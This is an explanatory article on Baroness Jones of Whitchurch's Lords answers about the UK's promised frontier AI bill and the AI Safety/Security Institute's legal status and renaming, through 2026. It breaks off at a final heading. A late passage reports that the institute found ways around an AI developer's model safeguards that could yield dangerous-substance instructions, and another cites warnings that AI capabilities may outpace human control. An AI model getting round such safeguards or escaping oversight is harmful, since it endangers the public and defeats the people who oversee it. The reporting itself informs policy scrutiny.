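# Baroness Jones of Whitchurch's answers in the House of Lords on frontier AI legislation

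## The minister, the promised bill and how questions in the Lords work

Maggie Jones, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, was a junior minister for digital policy in the United Kingdom's Labour government from July 2024 to September 2025. She sat in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of Parliament, where she told its members, called peers, what the government meant to do about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, made by a small number of companies. The government had promised a law, usually called the AI bill, that would impose duties on those companies. It had also promised a statutory footing for the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. An Act of Parliament would establish the institute and set its remit, so a minister alone could no longer abolish or redirect it. No such bill had reached Parliament when Jones left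 office.

Baroness Jones came to technology policy late. According to the UK government's official biography, *Baroness Jones of Whitchurch*, she was previously a trade union official and spent the last twelve years of that career as policy director of UNISON. She joined the Lords in 2006 and spoke for Labour in opposition on culture, then education, then the environment. The UK Parliament's list of her posts, also titled *Baroness Jones of Whitchurch*, shows her as opposition spokesperson on science, innovation and technology from 27 October 2023. Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024, and on 9 July she became a parliamentary under-secretary, the lowest of the three ministerial ranks, at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT ran AI policy until the government dissolved it in July 2026. She held the same rank at the Department for Business and Trade and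 was also a government whip. All three posts ended on 7 September 2025.

### Questions and statements

Most of what Jones told the Lords about AI came in reply to questions, and that format limits what a minister can usefully say. *Statements, questions and motions*, a chapter of the House of Lords' guide to its procedure, sets out the rules.

An oral question is a ten-minute exchange near the start of the day's sitting. The House takes up to four a day from Monday to Thursday, most of them drawn by ballot four weeks ahead. The minister first gives a prepared reply, which should not exceed 75 words. Other peers then ask supplementary questions, each of no more than two points, which the minister has to answer on the spot. The House of Lords' *Oral questions* (2025) reproduces a standing order that forbids debate and confines supplementaries to the subject of the original question.

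Jones's exchange of 30 July 2024 followed this pattern closely. According to Hansard (2024), the official report of what members say in Parliament, the Labour peer Lord Knight of Weymouth asked what plans the government had to regulate AI. Jones's opening reply was exactly 75 words long, including "My Lords". Six peers, including Knight, then each raised a different matter, including deepfakes in elections, live facial recognition and jobs. None of them got to ask a second supplementary question. A peer who gets a vague answer in these ten minutes can rarely follow it up and has to ask another question weeks later.

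Written questions are slower and leave less room for improvisation. After a peer tables one, the government should answer within ten working days and in no more than 500 words, and Parliament publishes the answer online. Ministers may decline to answer if finding the information would cost more than £850.

A minister makes a written ministerial statement without having been asked a question. It is published in Parliament's record without notice, and no exchange follows. The text is often a colleague's. On 16 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, technology secretary in the Conservative government of the time, made the statement *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024) to the House of Commons, and Viscount Camrose, her junior minister in the Lords, made it there the same day. Lords ministers also repeat spoken statements from the Commons, then take questions on them. In both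 cases the policy and most of the words are the Commons minister's, though the statement appears under the Lords minister's name.

Jones's answers are good evidence of what the government was prepared to commit itself to on a given day, but they show little about her own views. Peers address their questions to "His Majesty's Government" rather than to a person, and civil servants draft the opening reply and brief the minister for the supplementary questions. Under the convention of collective responsibility, ministers may argue in private but must defend in public whatever the government has agreed, or resign. Jones's answers would have read much the same whether she thought the AI bill too weak, too strong or unnecessary. The House has resolved that it is of "paramount importance" that ministers give accurate and truthful information. The opening reply is the best guide to policy, since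 officials have weighed its words. A loose phrase in reply to a supplementary deserves less trust.

### Two Lords ministers, one department

DSIT's other minister in the Lords was Patrick Vallance, Lord Vallance of Balham, a doctor and former Government Chief Scientific Adviser. He joined the House in July 2024 as minister of state, one rank above Jones.

The UK government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for the Future Digital Economy and Online Safety* lists online safety, digital markets, the National Data Library and technology investment among Jones's responsibilities, but not AI regulation. AI regulation and the institute were Feryal Clark's responsibility, according to the UK government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*. Clark was a member of the Commons and could not speak in the Lords, so someone else had to answer peers' questions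 about her policy on the AI bill. The House of Lords lets the government decide who answers.

Jones answered some questions on AI and Vallance answered others. Vallance spoke on AI legislation on 22 July 2024, and Jones answered Knight's question eight days later. In 2025 Vallance gave many of the answers on AI. Neither the subject of a question nor the department therefore shows which of them replied. A promise Vallance made in 2025 about the timing of the bill was a promise by the government in which Jones served, but she did not make it. If the wording of the promise changes between one of her answers and a later one of his, a change in the government's position is a likelier explanation than a disagreement between them.

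### What the government inherited

Labour inherited a system with almost no AI-specific law. Its newest part was AISI, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 by ministerial decision, without an Act. In an April 2024 statement published by the UK Parliament, Donelan called the institute the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI for the public interest and said it was already evaluating advanced systems. She had just signed an agreement with the United States under which the two countries' institutes would develop a shared approach to testing and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

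The institute had no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depended on what companies had agreed to. At Bletchley, leading developers accepted that governments should be able to test their next models both before and after release. At the following summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each undertook to publish a framework setting out the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. The law firm Pinsent Masons described the resulting system as oversight and testing of frontier AI by the institute before public use. That description was accurate as long as the companies cooperated, but no British law penalised a company that broke its commitments.

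For everything else, the Conservatives had chosen to regulate AI at the point of use, leaving most of it to the existing regulator in each field. In a 2023 white paper, they set out five principles and asked bodies such as the Information Commissioner's Office, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority to apply them. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate*, objected that these regulators had received no new powers, that there was no lead regulator, and that ministers expected them somehow to "join the dots".

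Viscount Camrose, who answered for the Conservative government, argued for waiting in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024). He said government should first understand the specific risks in each sector, because a law made too early would either be too narrow or lump all the risks together. His government did not rule out legislating later. Lord Young, a Conservative backbencher, quoted the prediction in its February 2024 policy paper of "legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured". By the spring of 2024, the two main parties disagreed more about when to legislate than about whether to do so.

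### Lord Holmes's bill

The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which was already before Parliament that spring, is easy to confuse with the bill Labour later promised. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative backbencher, had introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning a bill from a member who is not a minister. Such bills seldom become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time.

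Holmes explained the bill clause by clause in Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024), the record of the debate of 22 March. Clause 1 would create an AI authority to look across all the existing regulators, without replacing them, judge whether they could deal with AI, and identify gaps. As an example of a gap, he asked where a job applicant could go if an AI system wrongly dropped them from a shortlist. Clause 2 would write the white paper's principles into law. Later clauses provided for supervised trials of new products, an officer responsible for AI in each organisation that used it, labels on AI-made goods and services, and reports to the authority on the use of other people's data and intellectual property in training. Clause 8 allowed for offences and fines.

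Holmes's proposal was broader than Labour's promised AI bill, which was to bind only the few companies developing frontier AI. He wanted one body with a view of all AI in every sector, including the tools a firm buys for recruitment. He asked those who wanted to wait what ministers would know in twelve months that they did not know already.

Labour's front bench was sympathetic to the bill but avoided endorsing it. Jones held the science and technology brief at the time, but two colleagues gave the front-bench speeches. On 22 March Baroness Twycross stood in for Lord Leong, who was absent, and told the House that she would use much of what he had prepared. Front-bench speeches, in opposition or in government, seldom reveal the speaker's private views. Twycross accused the Conservatives of procrastinating and called it unfortunate that the white paper proposed no new AI regulator. On frontier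 AI, she said that "Self-regulation is simply not enough" and that a Labour government would require safety reports from developers. She welcomed "the principles behind" the bill but said that Labour remained open-minded about the solution.

Leong spoke again at the third reading on 10 May, the bill's last stage in the Lords. According to Hansard, he told the House that a Labour government "would urgently introduce binding regulation", though Labour did not act urgently once in office. He warned that the most powerful models could, if left unchecked, help terrorists to build weapons. He too supported the bill's principles and wished it well in the Commons. Neither of them promised to set up Holmes's authority.

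Holmes, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, thanked the Labour front bench for its support that day and called it strange that the Bletchley summit had produced only a voluntary code. His bill lapsed a fortnight later, when Parliament closed for the general election. He brought it back on 4 March 2025, and the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only a first reading, which is a formality without debate.

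### From the manifesto to the King's Speech

Labour's plan for frontier AI companies predated its manifesto. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesperson and later the secretary of state at DSIT, proposed a statutory code that would require AI companies to share test data, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, understood the aim as making the existing voluntary commitments legally binding without changing their content, in *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* Such a law would have been modest, since it would have required companies to do what they had already said they would do.

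Labour's 2024 manifesto, *Change*, was less specific. In its sentence on AI, which Computer Weekly quoted, the party promised to "ensure the safe development and use of AI models" through "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes.

The King's Speech followed on 17 July 2024. The monarch reads it out at the opening of a parliamentary session, but the government writes it to set out the laws that ministers plan to introduce. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) says that the government "will seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to "place requirements on ...".

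Both sentences have the same target, but the second makes a weaker commitment. Labour had said it would introduce regulation, while the government said it would seek to establish legislation, and only legislation that was appropriate. The second sentence omits the deepfake ban and the word "binding", though requirements in an Act are binding anyway. It also replaces "the handful of companies" with "those working to develop" the models, which could include more developers. Neither sentence mentions AISI, so the promise to put the institute on a statutory footing comes from what ministers later told Parliament.

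The lack of a named AI bill in the speech is probably more informative than any of these changes of wording. The official text gives the name of a bill in square brackets after most of the promised laws, but not after the sentence on AI. *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the background notes from the Prime Minister's Office, listed the bills one by one and included no AI bill. The Institute for Government, a think tank, counted 40 bills in all, the most since 2005, so ministers had not been reluctant to name legislation. Euronews (2024) reported that observers had widely expected an AI bill that day. A government can introduce bills that were not in the speech, so the omission did not rule one out, but it meant that in July 2024 the AI bill had no title, no published outline and no place in the queue for parliamentary time.

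On 22 July, Vallance opened the debate on the speech. He returned to the manifesto's language, saying the government "will bring forward highly targeted legislation", with binding regulations for "the handful of companies" at the frontier, but he gave no date (Hansard, *King's Speech (4th Day)*, 2024). Later in the debate, Clement-Jones welcomed Jones and Vallance to their posts and hoped that the failure to announce a bill was "a mere timing issue" (Hansard, *King's Speech (4th Day) Debate*).

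## What she said in 2024 the bill would cover

Jones first described the AI bill to the Lords on 26 July 2024, four days after that debate, when she repeated a written statement by Peter Kyle, the secretary of state. Her statement, UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), has the reference HLWS24. Apart from her opening sentence, it is identical to the Commons version on the UK Parliament website. She answered Lord Knight's oral question on 30 July and gave a written answer the next day. Nothing she said about the bill later that year was as detailed.

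Most of the statement is about growth. Kyle announced that he had appointed Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur and chair of the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to develop the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Clifford was to recommend by September how the government could support the AI industry, provide enough computing power, attract skilled people and spread the use of AI through the economy and public services. Kyle cited International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could eventually raise British productivity by up to 1.5 per cent a year. Only the last four of his ten paragraphs discuss the bill, which, unlike the Action Plan, had no named author or deadline. He argued for the bill partly on grounds of growth, saying it would end "regulatory uncertainty for AI developers" and boost business confidence.

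The 30 July exchange is on Parallel Parliament (2024), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. Written answer HL152 is in the same site's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The commitments in the three texts overlap, but only the statement includes all of them.

| Commitment | Statement, 26 July | Opening oral answer, 30 July | Written answer, 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | Requirements on "the small number of developers of the most powerful AI models" | "Targeted requirements on a handful of companies" | "Binding regulations on the handful of companies" |
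| Statutory footing for AISI | Yes, with a permanent remit | Yes, with a permanent remit | Not mentioned |
| No new rules for users of AI | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Consultation | To begin "shortly" | In public, before legislation | Not mentioned |

"Small number" and "handful" mean the same thing, and Jones did not say how the government would decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. The gaps in the written answer are probably harmless, because the question was how ministers would stop regulation from damaging innovation and Britain's competitive advantage, and Jones answered it mostly with Kyle's sentence about growth and certainty. In her oral answer she said "as set out in the King's Speech, we will establish legislation", which was firmer than the speech's promise to "seek to establish" it.

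On 26 July the consultation was to start "shortly". Four days later Jones promised only that it would come before the legislation, without giving a date. The 75-word limit may have left her no room for one.

None of the three texts explains what the companies would have to do. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, was slightly more specific in a written answer of 14 October, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She said the law would build on the voluntary commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Lord Vallance repeated this in a debate on 21 November, published in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). But when peers asked him about mandatory safety testing, he said he thought the existing voluntary model was "the correct one", so it is unclear whether the binding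 requirements would have included testing.

### The six peers of 30 July

Knight asked about deepfakes made to distort elections, and whether the government would extend regulation to political advertising, as a Lords committee had recommended in 2020. Jones said the government had been well prepared for the July election, and that the Online Safety Act put new requirements on social media platforms to remove illegal misinformation swiftly, including AI-generated material. As she described it, that duty would not cover a misleading video that broke no law. She said ministers were "still assessing the need for further legislation". She did not answer the question about political advertising.

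Lord Clement-Jones asked whether the planned AI legislation would protect people from live facial recognition, which he said the EU and other jurisdictions were banning or restricting. Jones again cited existing law first, saying that data protection, equality and human rights legislation already governed the technology, along with police guidance. She said each country could decide its own rules, then added that the question of privacy would "come forward" while the government prepared the future legislation.

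Lord Holmes complained that AI developers were using the work of musicians, writers and artists without consent or payment, and said it was surely time to legislate. Jones cited no existing law in her reply. She called the matter complex and a priority, and said that finding a balance would take "thoughtful engagement and consultation". The government would take this up, she said, in its consultation on the new law.

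Lord Evans of Weardale, a crossbencher (a peer outside the party groups), feared that using AI in official decisions could undermine objectivity and accountability. He asked Jones to confirm that the government would consider this as it moved towards regulation. She agreed that some systems were still inaccurate, but said that AI could detect up to 13 per cent more breast cancers than humans. She left the remaining issues until "the draft legislation comes before us".

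Viscount Camrose, by then speaking for the Conservative opposition, attacked the government's claim that regulation would attract investment. He asked what ministers made of the gap between AI investment in Britain and in the EU, and of Meta's announcement that it was pausing some AI training because of the EU's AI Act. Jones replied that the EU had "introduced comprehensive legislation", whereas Britain wanted a "highly targeted" law on the safety risks of the most powerful models. She did not mention the investment figures or Meta.

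This was her clearest statement of the bill's limits. The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk across the whole economy. It bans some, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and places heavy duties on others, such as software for choosing between job applicants. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable. Only the rules for general-purpose models would have had a counterpart in the British bill. The bill would therefore have been narrower than the AI Act, but this did not mean that frontier developers would face lighter duties in Britain than in the EU. Nobody could have judged that in July 2024, because the government had not published any proposed duties.

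Jones also told Camrose that co-ordination with the EU, the US and other allies was "critical to making sure that these measures are effective". She gave no reason, but Camrose supplied one when he questioned Vallance on 17 October, pointing out that developers could easily move their work out of any country whose rules they disliked (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Britain was especially exposed because most of the companies the bill targeted were American. If Jones was right, the bill's success depended partly on governments that had promised Britain nothing. She did not say whether the EU or the US mattered more. Vallance was more willing to choose, telling the House in October that the US seemed to be taking a similar route and in November that Britain's approach was closer to the American one.

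The last question came from Lord Hannett of Everton, a Labour peer whom the Institute for the Future of Work had briefed on how AI affects jobs. He asked about job losses and, "if possible", the timeline for regulation. Jones gave no timeline. On jobs, she spoke about unfair dismissal rather than unemployment. She said there had been "very worrying cases where people have been sacked by a computer" and that the government wanted people to have more right to deal with a human being. She hoped that a separate data bill would "pick up some of those issues".

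Jones gave a direct answer only to Camrose, and only to part of his question. She relied mainly on existing law in her replies to Knight and Clement-Jones, and on the data bill in her reply to Hannett. She deferred Holmes's and Evans's questions to an AI bill that had no date.

### A narrow bill with a long list of subjects

Jones had just said the bill would target a handful of companies and the safety of their models. That is hard to reconcile with her replies to peers that facial recognition, creators' rights and standards in public life would all come up alongside it.

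Two of those subjects conflict directly with Kyle's written statement, which ruled out "new rules for those using AI" and which Jones had repeated four days earlier. A police force that scans a crowd is using AI, and so is an official who relies on software to decide a claim. A duty to pay for training data or disclose it would fall on developers, so copyright could have gone into a bill about developers, though not into one confined to safety.

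On a charitable reading, Jones was promising discussion, not specific provisions. She said facial recognition would "come forward" while ministers prepared the law, copyright would be part of the consultation, and peers would debate public standards when they saw a draft. She never said the bill would contain a clause on any of them. She was also answering without notice, three weeks into the job, and a minister in that position will naturally tell a peer there will be a chance to raise the point later.

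A critic would answer that this was a convenient way to avoid saying no. Each peer had asked about something that the government did not intend to put in the bill, and Jones could have said so. Instead she let them hope, which she could do because the bill had not yet been written.

The charitable reading describes what she said more accurately, but what ministers said that autumn largely supported the critic. On 17 October Vallance told the House that the bill was "only about those general models". When the Green peer Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb asked him whether ministers would consider regulating facial recognition, he said that other regulation already covered it, and he did not suggest that the AI bill would add anything.

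The government separated copyright from the bill more slowly. At the Labour conference in September, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), Clark said she was "in the process of bringing forward legislation" to clarify the use of copyrighted material in training. She then corrected herself, saying that the government was holding round tables with the industries concerned. On 11 November Clement-Jones asked Jones whether future AI legislation would oblige developers to keep records of their training data. According to Parallel Parliament's account of that day, Jones did not commit herself and apologised for sounding "a bit like a stuck record". She told another peer that she wanted a solution that "does not require the long legislative process". Ten days later Vallance announced a formal consultation on copyright, which he treated separately from the one on the AI bill, although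 Jones had told Holmes in July that a single consultation would cover both.

### Her later answers on the bill

Jones returned to the AI bill on 19 November, when the Lords debated the general principles of the Data (Use and Access) Bill at its second reading. This was the data law she had mentioned to Hannett. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, another law firm, noted that peers' chief complaint was the data bill's "lack of AI-related protection". Three peers, Baroness Kidron, Viscount Colville and Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, asked about the government's plans to regulate AI and when it would legislate.

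Her reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024), was weaker than the one she had given Knight. She said the government was committed to "appropriate legislation" for companies developing the most powerful systems, repeating the cautious adjective from the King's Speech. It would work with industry, civil society and experts "before legislation is drawn up", and she would update the House "in due course". She did not mention AISI or promise a public consultation. In July she had suggested to Evans that draft legislation was on its way, but it seems nobody had started drafting it by November.

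The missing commitments are weak evidence of a change in policy, because Jones was closing a long debate on another bill and had dozens of points to cover. Two days later Vallance repeated the "handful of companies" and the statutory footing, and promised an "extensive consultation". But the timetable had slipped from "shortly" to "in due course" in Vallance's opening answer of 17 October, though later in the same exchange he spoke of starting to consult "over the next few months". Neither minister gave a date in November, and the government never published the consultation while Jones was in office.

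### Automated decisions by public bodies

Jones said more about AI when asked about harms the frontier bill would not cover, and she usually pointed to existing law or policy that already dealt with them. That autumn the Bishop of St Albans asked in writing whether the government would ban apps that create nude deepfakes. In her answer, which is in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of St Albans asks about regulation of new technologies* (2024), she listed the offences that already applied to child abuse material and to sharing intimate images. She also cited the Online Safety Act and repeated the manifesto promise to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, but she did not say whether the apps themselves would become illegal.

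The fullest example came on 13 December 2024, when the Lords debated a private member's bill from Clement-Jones on automated decisions by public authorities. According to Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024), the bill would have required an authority to assess an algorithmic system's likely impact and publish a record of it before using the system. Authorities would also have had to enter such systems in a public register and give people meaningful information about decisions that affected them. Other clauses covered monitoring, staff training, redress and a ban on buying certain systems.

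This draft legislation dealt with the subject Evans had raised in July. Jones said the government understood its intent but had "reservations", and did not believe a law requiring either impact assessments or transparency records was necessary "at this time".

She had two main arguments. The first rested on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool, what its risks are and what alternatives they considered. It was already compulsory for government departments. She said ministers had deliberately required it through policy rather than law because a policy was easier to test and revise. In committee on the data bill the following week, she explained that the government enforced the requirement by making any team that asked for money for a relevant tool commit to publishing a record before it received the funds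 (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*).

Her second argument was that data protection law already gave people the right to find out about decisions made entirely by machine, challenge them and ask for a human to intervene. The data bill would add that human involvement had to be "meaningful", so having an employee rubber-stamp the computer's conclusion would not be enough.

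In a letter to Camrose of 6 January 2025, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2025), Jones reported that the government had published 14 new transparency records on 17 December and would add many more over the coming months. She said that anyone reviewing a machine's decision should be competent and have the authority to correct it. She also listed official guidance, including frameworks on generative AI and data ethics, and said it reflected the principles of the Conservatives' 2023 white paper. She does not mention the frontier bill in the three-page letter, and she defends regulation at the point of use much as Camrose did in office.

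This position was consistent with the promise of no new rules for users, and the point about flexibility was reasonable for a standard that departments had only begun to apply. But the government was willing to leave the transparency standard to a mandate that later ministers could withdraw without asking Parliament, even though it wanted an Act of Parliament to make AISI's remit permanent.

The legal safeguards also had a gap, because they applied only to solely automated decisions. Clement-Jones argued in committee that they should cover mostly automated ones too. The Conservative peer Lord Lucas said he had studied the relevant clause and could not find the protections Jones had described. He asked her to show him how they would work for a job applicant, and she promised to write. On workplace AI more broadly, Jones had told Hannett in July that she hoped the data bill would deal with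 some of it. She now said that employment law was more suitable than data protection law alone, and pointed to the Employment Rights Bill.

Clement-Jones's bill passed the Lords without the government's support. In September 2025, the month Jones left office, UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* still listed it as waiting in the Commons.

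## The AI Safety Institute's place in law and its change of name

In July 2024 Jones promised AISI a statutory footing and a permanent remit, but did not promise it any powers. A permanent remit would not by itself let the institute make companies do anything, and most of the questions that MPs and peers asked after 2024 were about powers.

An Act to establish the institute could have been a few clauses long. It would have had to create the body and define its purpose, and it might have set out who appoints its head and how it reports to Parliament. A minister who wanted to abolish the institute or change its purpose would then have needed Parliament to amend the Act. Over the next two years, a secretary of state renamed the institute and excluded some subjects from its work, and a new prime minister moved it to another department, all without a vote. A statutory remit might not have prevented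 the move, since governments can usually reorganise departments without a new Act. It would have protected only the subjects written into it, and it would not have guaranteed the institute a budget.

Requiring companies to hand over their models for testing would have taken further clauses, as would a power to block a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists these as two of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. It points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if AISI and the developer disagree about the model's safety. A permanent institute without these powers would have depended on the companies as much as the existing one did. The AI bill's duties on developers might have included access for testing, but Jones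 never said so, and Vallance told peers in November 2024 that he preferred the voluntary model.

### From "statutory footing" to silence

Vallance was still promising a statutory footing that November, but the wording had changed by 3 February 2025, when Kyle made a written statement on the cyber security of AI (HLWS404 in the Lords), mostly to announce a voluntary code of practice. One paragraph of Kyle's *The Government response to the Call for Views on the cyber security of AI* (2025) is about the AI bill. It still includes the promise of "binding requirements on the handful of companies", but says only that the legislation will "strengthen the role of the AI Safety Institute", with no mention of a statutory footing or a permanent remit.

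Three weeks later, on 24 February, Kyle told Parliament that he was renaming the institute. His statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025, Lords reference HLWS454), does not mention legislation.

The phrase "strengthen the role", used on 3 February, is weak evidence of a retreat. It could have meant a statutory footing, something less, or something more, since new powers would strengthen the institute's role more than permanence would. Kyle was also summarising the bill in passing, in a statement about something else. His silence on 24 February is stronger evidence. He was explaining to Parliament what the institute was for and whom it would work with, and adjusting its remit himself, but he did not mention the law that was supposed to put that remit beyond a minister's control. Even so, a minister can leave a promise out of a statement without having dropped it. The retreat became clear only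 in July, when Feryal Clark had to answer a direct question.

Both statements are Kyle's. The Lords versions open with "my Right Honourable Friend", which either Jones or Vallance could have said. Vallance is perhaps more likely to have repeated them. According to Parallel Parliament, he answered a written question about the cyber security code on 18 February and another, on AI and national security, the day after the renaming statement, already using the institute's new name. But Jones was answering for the same department, so neither text is reliable evidence of anything she said.

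### The announcement in Munich

Kyle had announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The Paris AI summit had ended a few days before. The government's press release, which the defence industry body ADS reposted as *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), said that protecting national security and protecting citizens from crime would become "founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI.

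On 24 February he gave his reasons in the written statement and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He said in both that the institute concentrated on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and enable fraud and child sexual abuse. It would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and a new criminal misuse team would research crime jointly with the Home Office. The institute would also test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In the statement he praised American companies for taking security seriously but said that all models needed scrutiny, presumably with Chinese developers in mind.

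The statement and the letter give slightly different reasons for the name change. According to the statement, the new name better reflects the priorities that the team had "always focussed on". In the letter, Kyle (2025) adds that the change "brings us into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". The two texts also differ on bias and free speech. The statement describes the institute's existing work, which "doesn't centre on" them, while the letter's wording, that it "will not focus on" them, is closer to an instruction. Kyle assigned both subjects to other parts of his department, naming the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant scheme, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that an AI system is fit to use.

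"Security" is a narrower word than "safety" because it usually implies an enemy, such as a terrorist or a hacker. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, notes that the government had defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI "whether accidental or deliberate". Kyle still included accidental harm. In both texts he cited the warning in the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

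The institute kept working on that risk after the renaming. In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that its research focused partly on tracking capabilities that would "test the limits of human control", according to Westminster Brief. That November its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read part of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

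### Whether the work had changed

Kyle said in February 2025 that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that security had been its focus from the start. LBC's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, a Press Association report, quotes two critics who disagreed. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope. He said it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan for the harms they had promised to tackle through the institute, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

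The critics were right about the remit. When Rishi Sunak launched the institute, he said it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, and its remit still included AI's wider effects on society when it was renamed. Kyle and Hogarth may have been right about how most of the staff spent their time. Crime and security were already part of the job, and the careful phrase "doesn't centre on" leaves room for some work on bias. The news service MLex described the role as "broadened" in *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), because it was looking at the new work on crime. Nobody at the time disputed that testing frontier models would continue. Kyle changed the list of harms that the institute would look for, and he could do so by announcement because no Act had set it.

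Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, feared instead that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would make AI systems appear safe before they were ready for military use. In AI Now's statement on the renaming, Khlaaf argued that evaluators must be "insulated from industry partnerships". Kyle had said that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the frontier companies. Without a legal right to see the models, the institute had little choice but to rely on those partnerships. A developer that disliked one of its findings could refuse to hand over the next model, so the institute has a reason to be tactful, though it may never act on it.

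Jones appears to have said nothing in public about the new name. The institute was Clark's responsibility. Her nearest opportunity to mention the name was written answer HL6242, of 10 April 2025, to a question from Baroness Griffin of Princethorpe about plans for an ethical framework for AI. According to the UK Parliament's record, Jones first said that the government recognised the importance of responsible and ethical AI, then turned straight to AI assurance. This matches Kyle's letter, in which he left questions of fairness to assurance rather than the institute.

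### Direct questions about powers

On 10 July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark replied eight days later, but her answer, published as *AI Security Institute* (2025), does not mention the institute. She calls AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and says that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. On 21 July Vallance told the Lords that the government agreed safety was very important. According to Parallel Parliament, he then described how the institute was testing companies' models and helping them to build in safety requirements. He offered this voluntary work as the government's answer on safety.

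In October 2025, a peer asked Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who answered for DSIT in the Lords after Jones left, whether the government would expand the institute's advisory role to include "binding regulatory functions". Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said that the institute was committed to rigorous scientific research and that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, gave a similar answer in April 2026, when an MP asked him about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone developed AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He said the institute's role was to build an evidence base and inform government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament.

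These answers all cover only "most" AI, or in Narayan's case "the vast majority". In 2024 the government planned for existing regulators to handle most AI and for a new law to deal with the few frontier developers those regulators could not easily reach. Clark, Lloyd and Narayan were asked about the new law but described only the role of existing regulators. None of them said that the government had abandoned its plan to put the institute on a statutory footing. But a minister who still intended to legislate for the institute would have had good reason to say so when asked, as Jones readily did in July 2024.

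The sharpest exchange came on 16 June 2026, shortly after the US government forced the American developer Anthropic to withdraw two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A minister told the Lords that the institute had been one of the few organisations with access to both before release. One peer asked whether it would draw up "red lines" for AI systems and whether the government would put them in the promised AI bill. The minister talked about supporting regulators and did not mention the bill. Another peer said that the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, including weaknesses that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released Fable anyway. The peer asked whether the government would now give the institute a statutory power to "delay or prevent the launch" of dangerous models.

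Westminster Brief records that the minister did not dispute this account. She said that the institute had tested the models, that the government had advised British companies on how to protect themselves, and that sector regulators were "best placed to know what those risks are". Relying on sector regulators is reasonable for deciding how a bank or a hospital should use a model, but it is a poor answer to a question about whether the model should be released at all, which no sector regulator decides. The 2024 promise would not have met the peer's demand either, because an institute with a permanent remit could still only have advised Anthropic to wait.

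### The institute in late 2026

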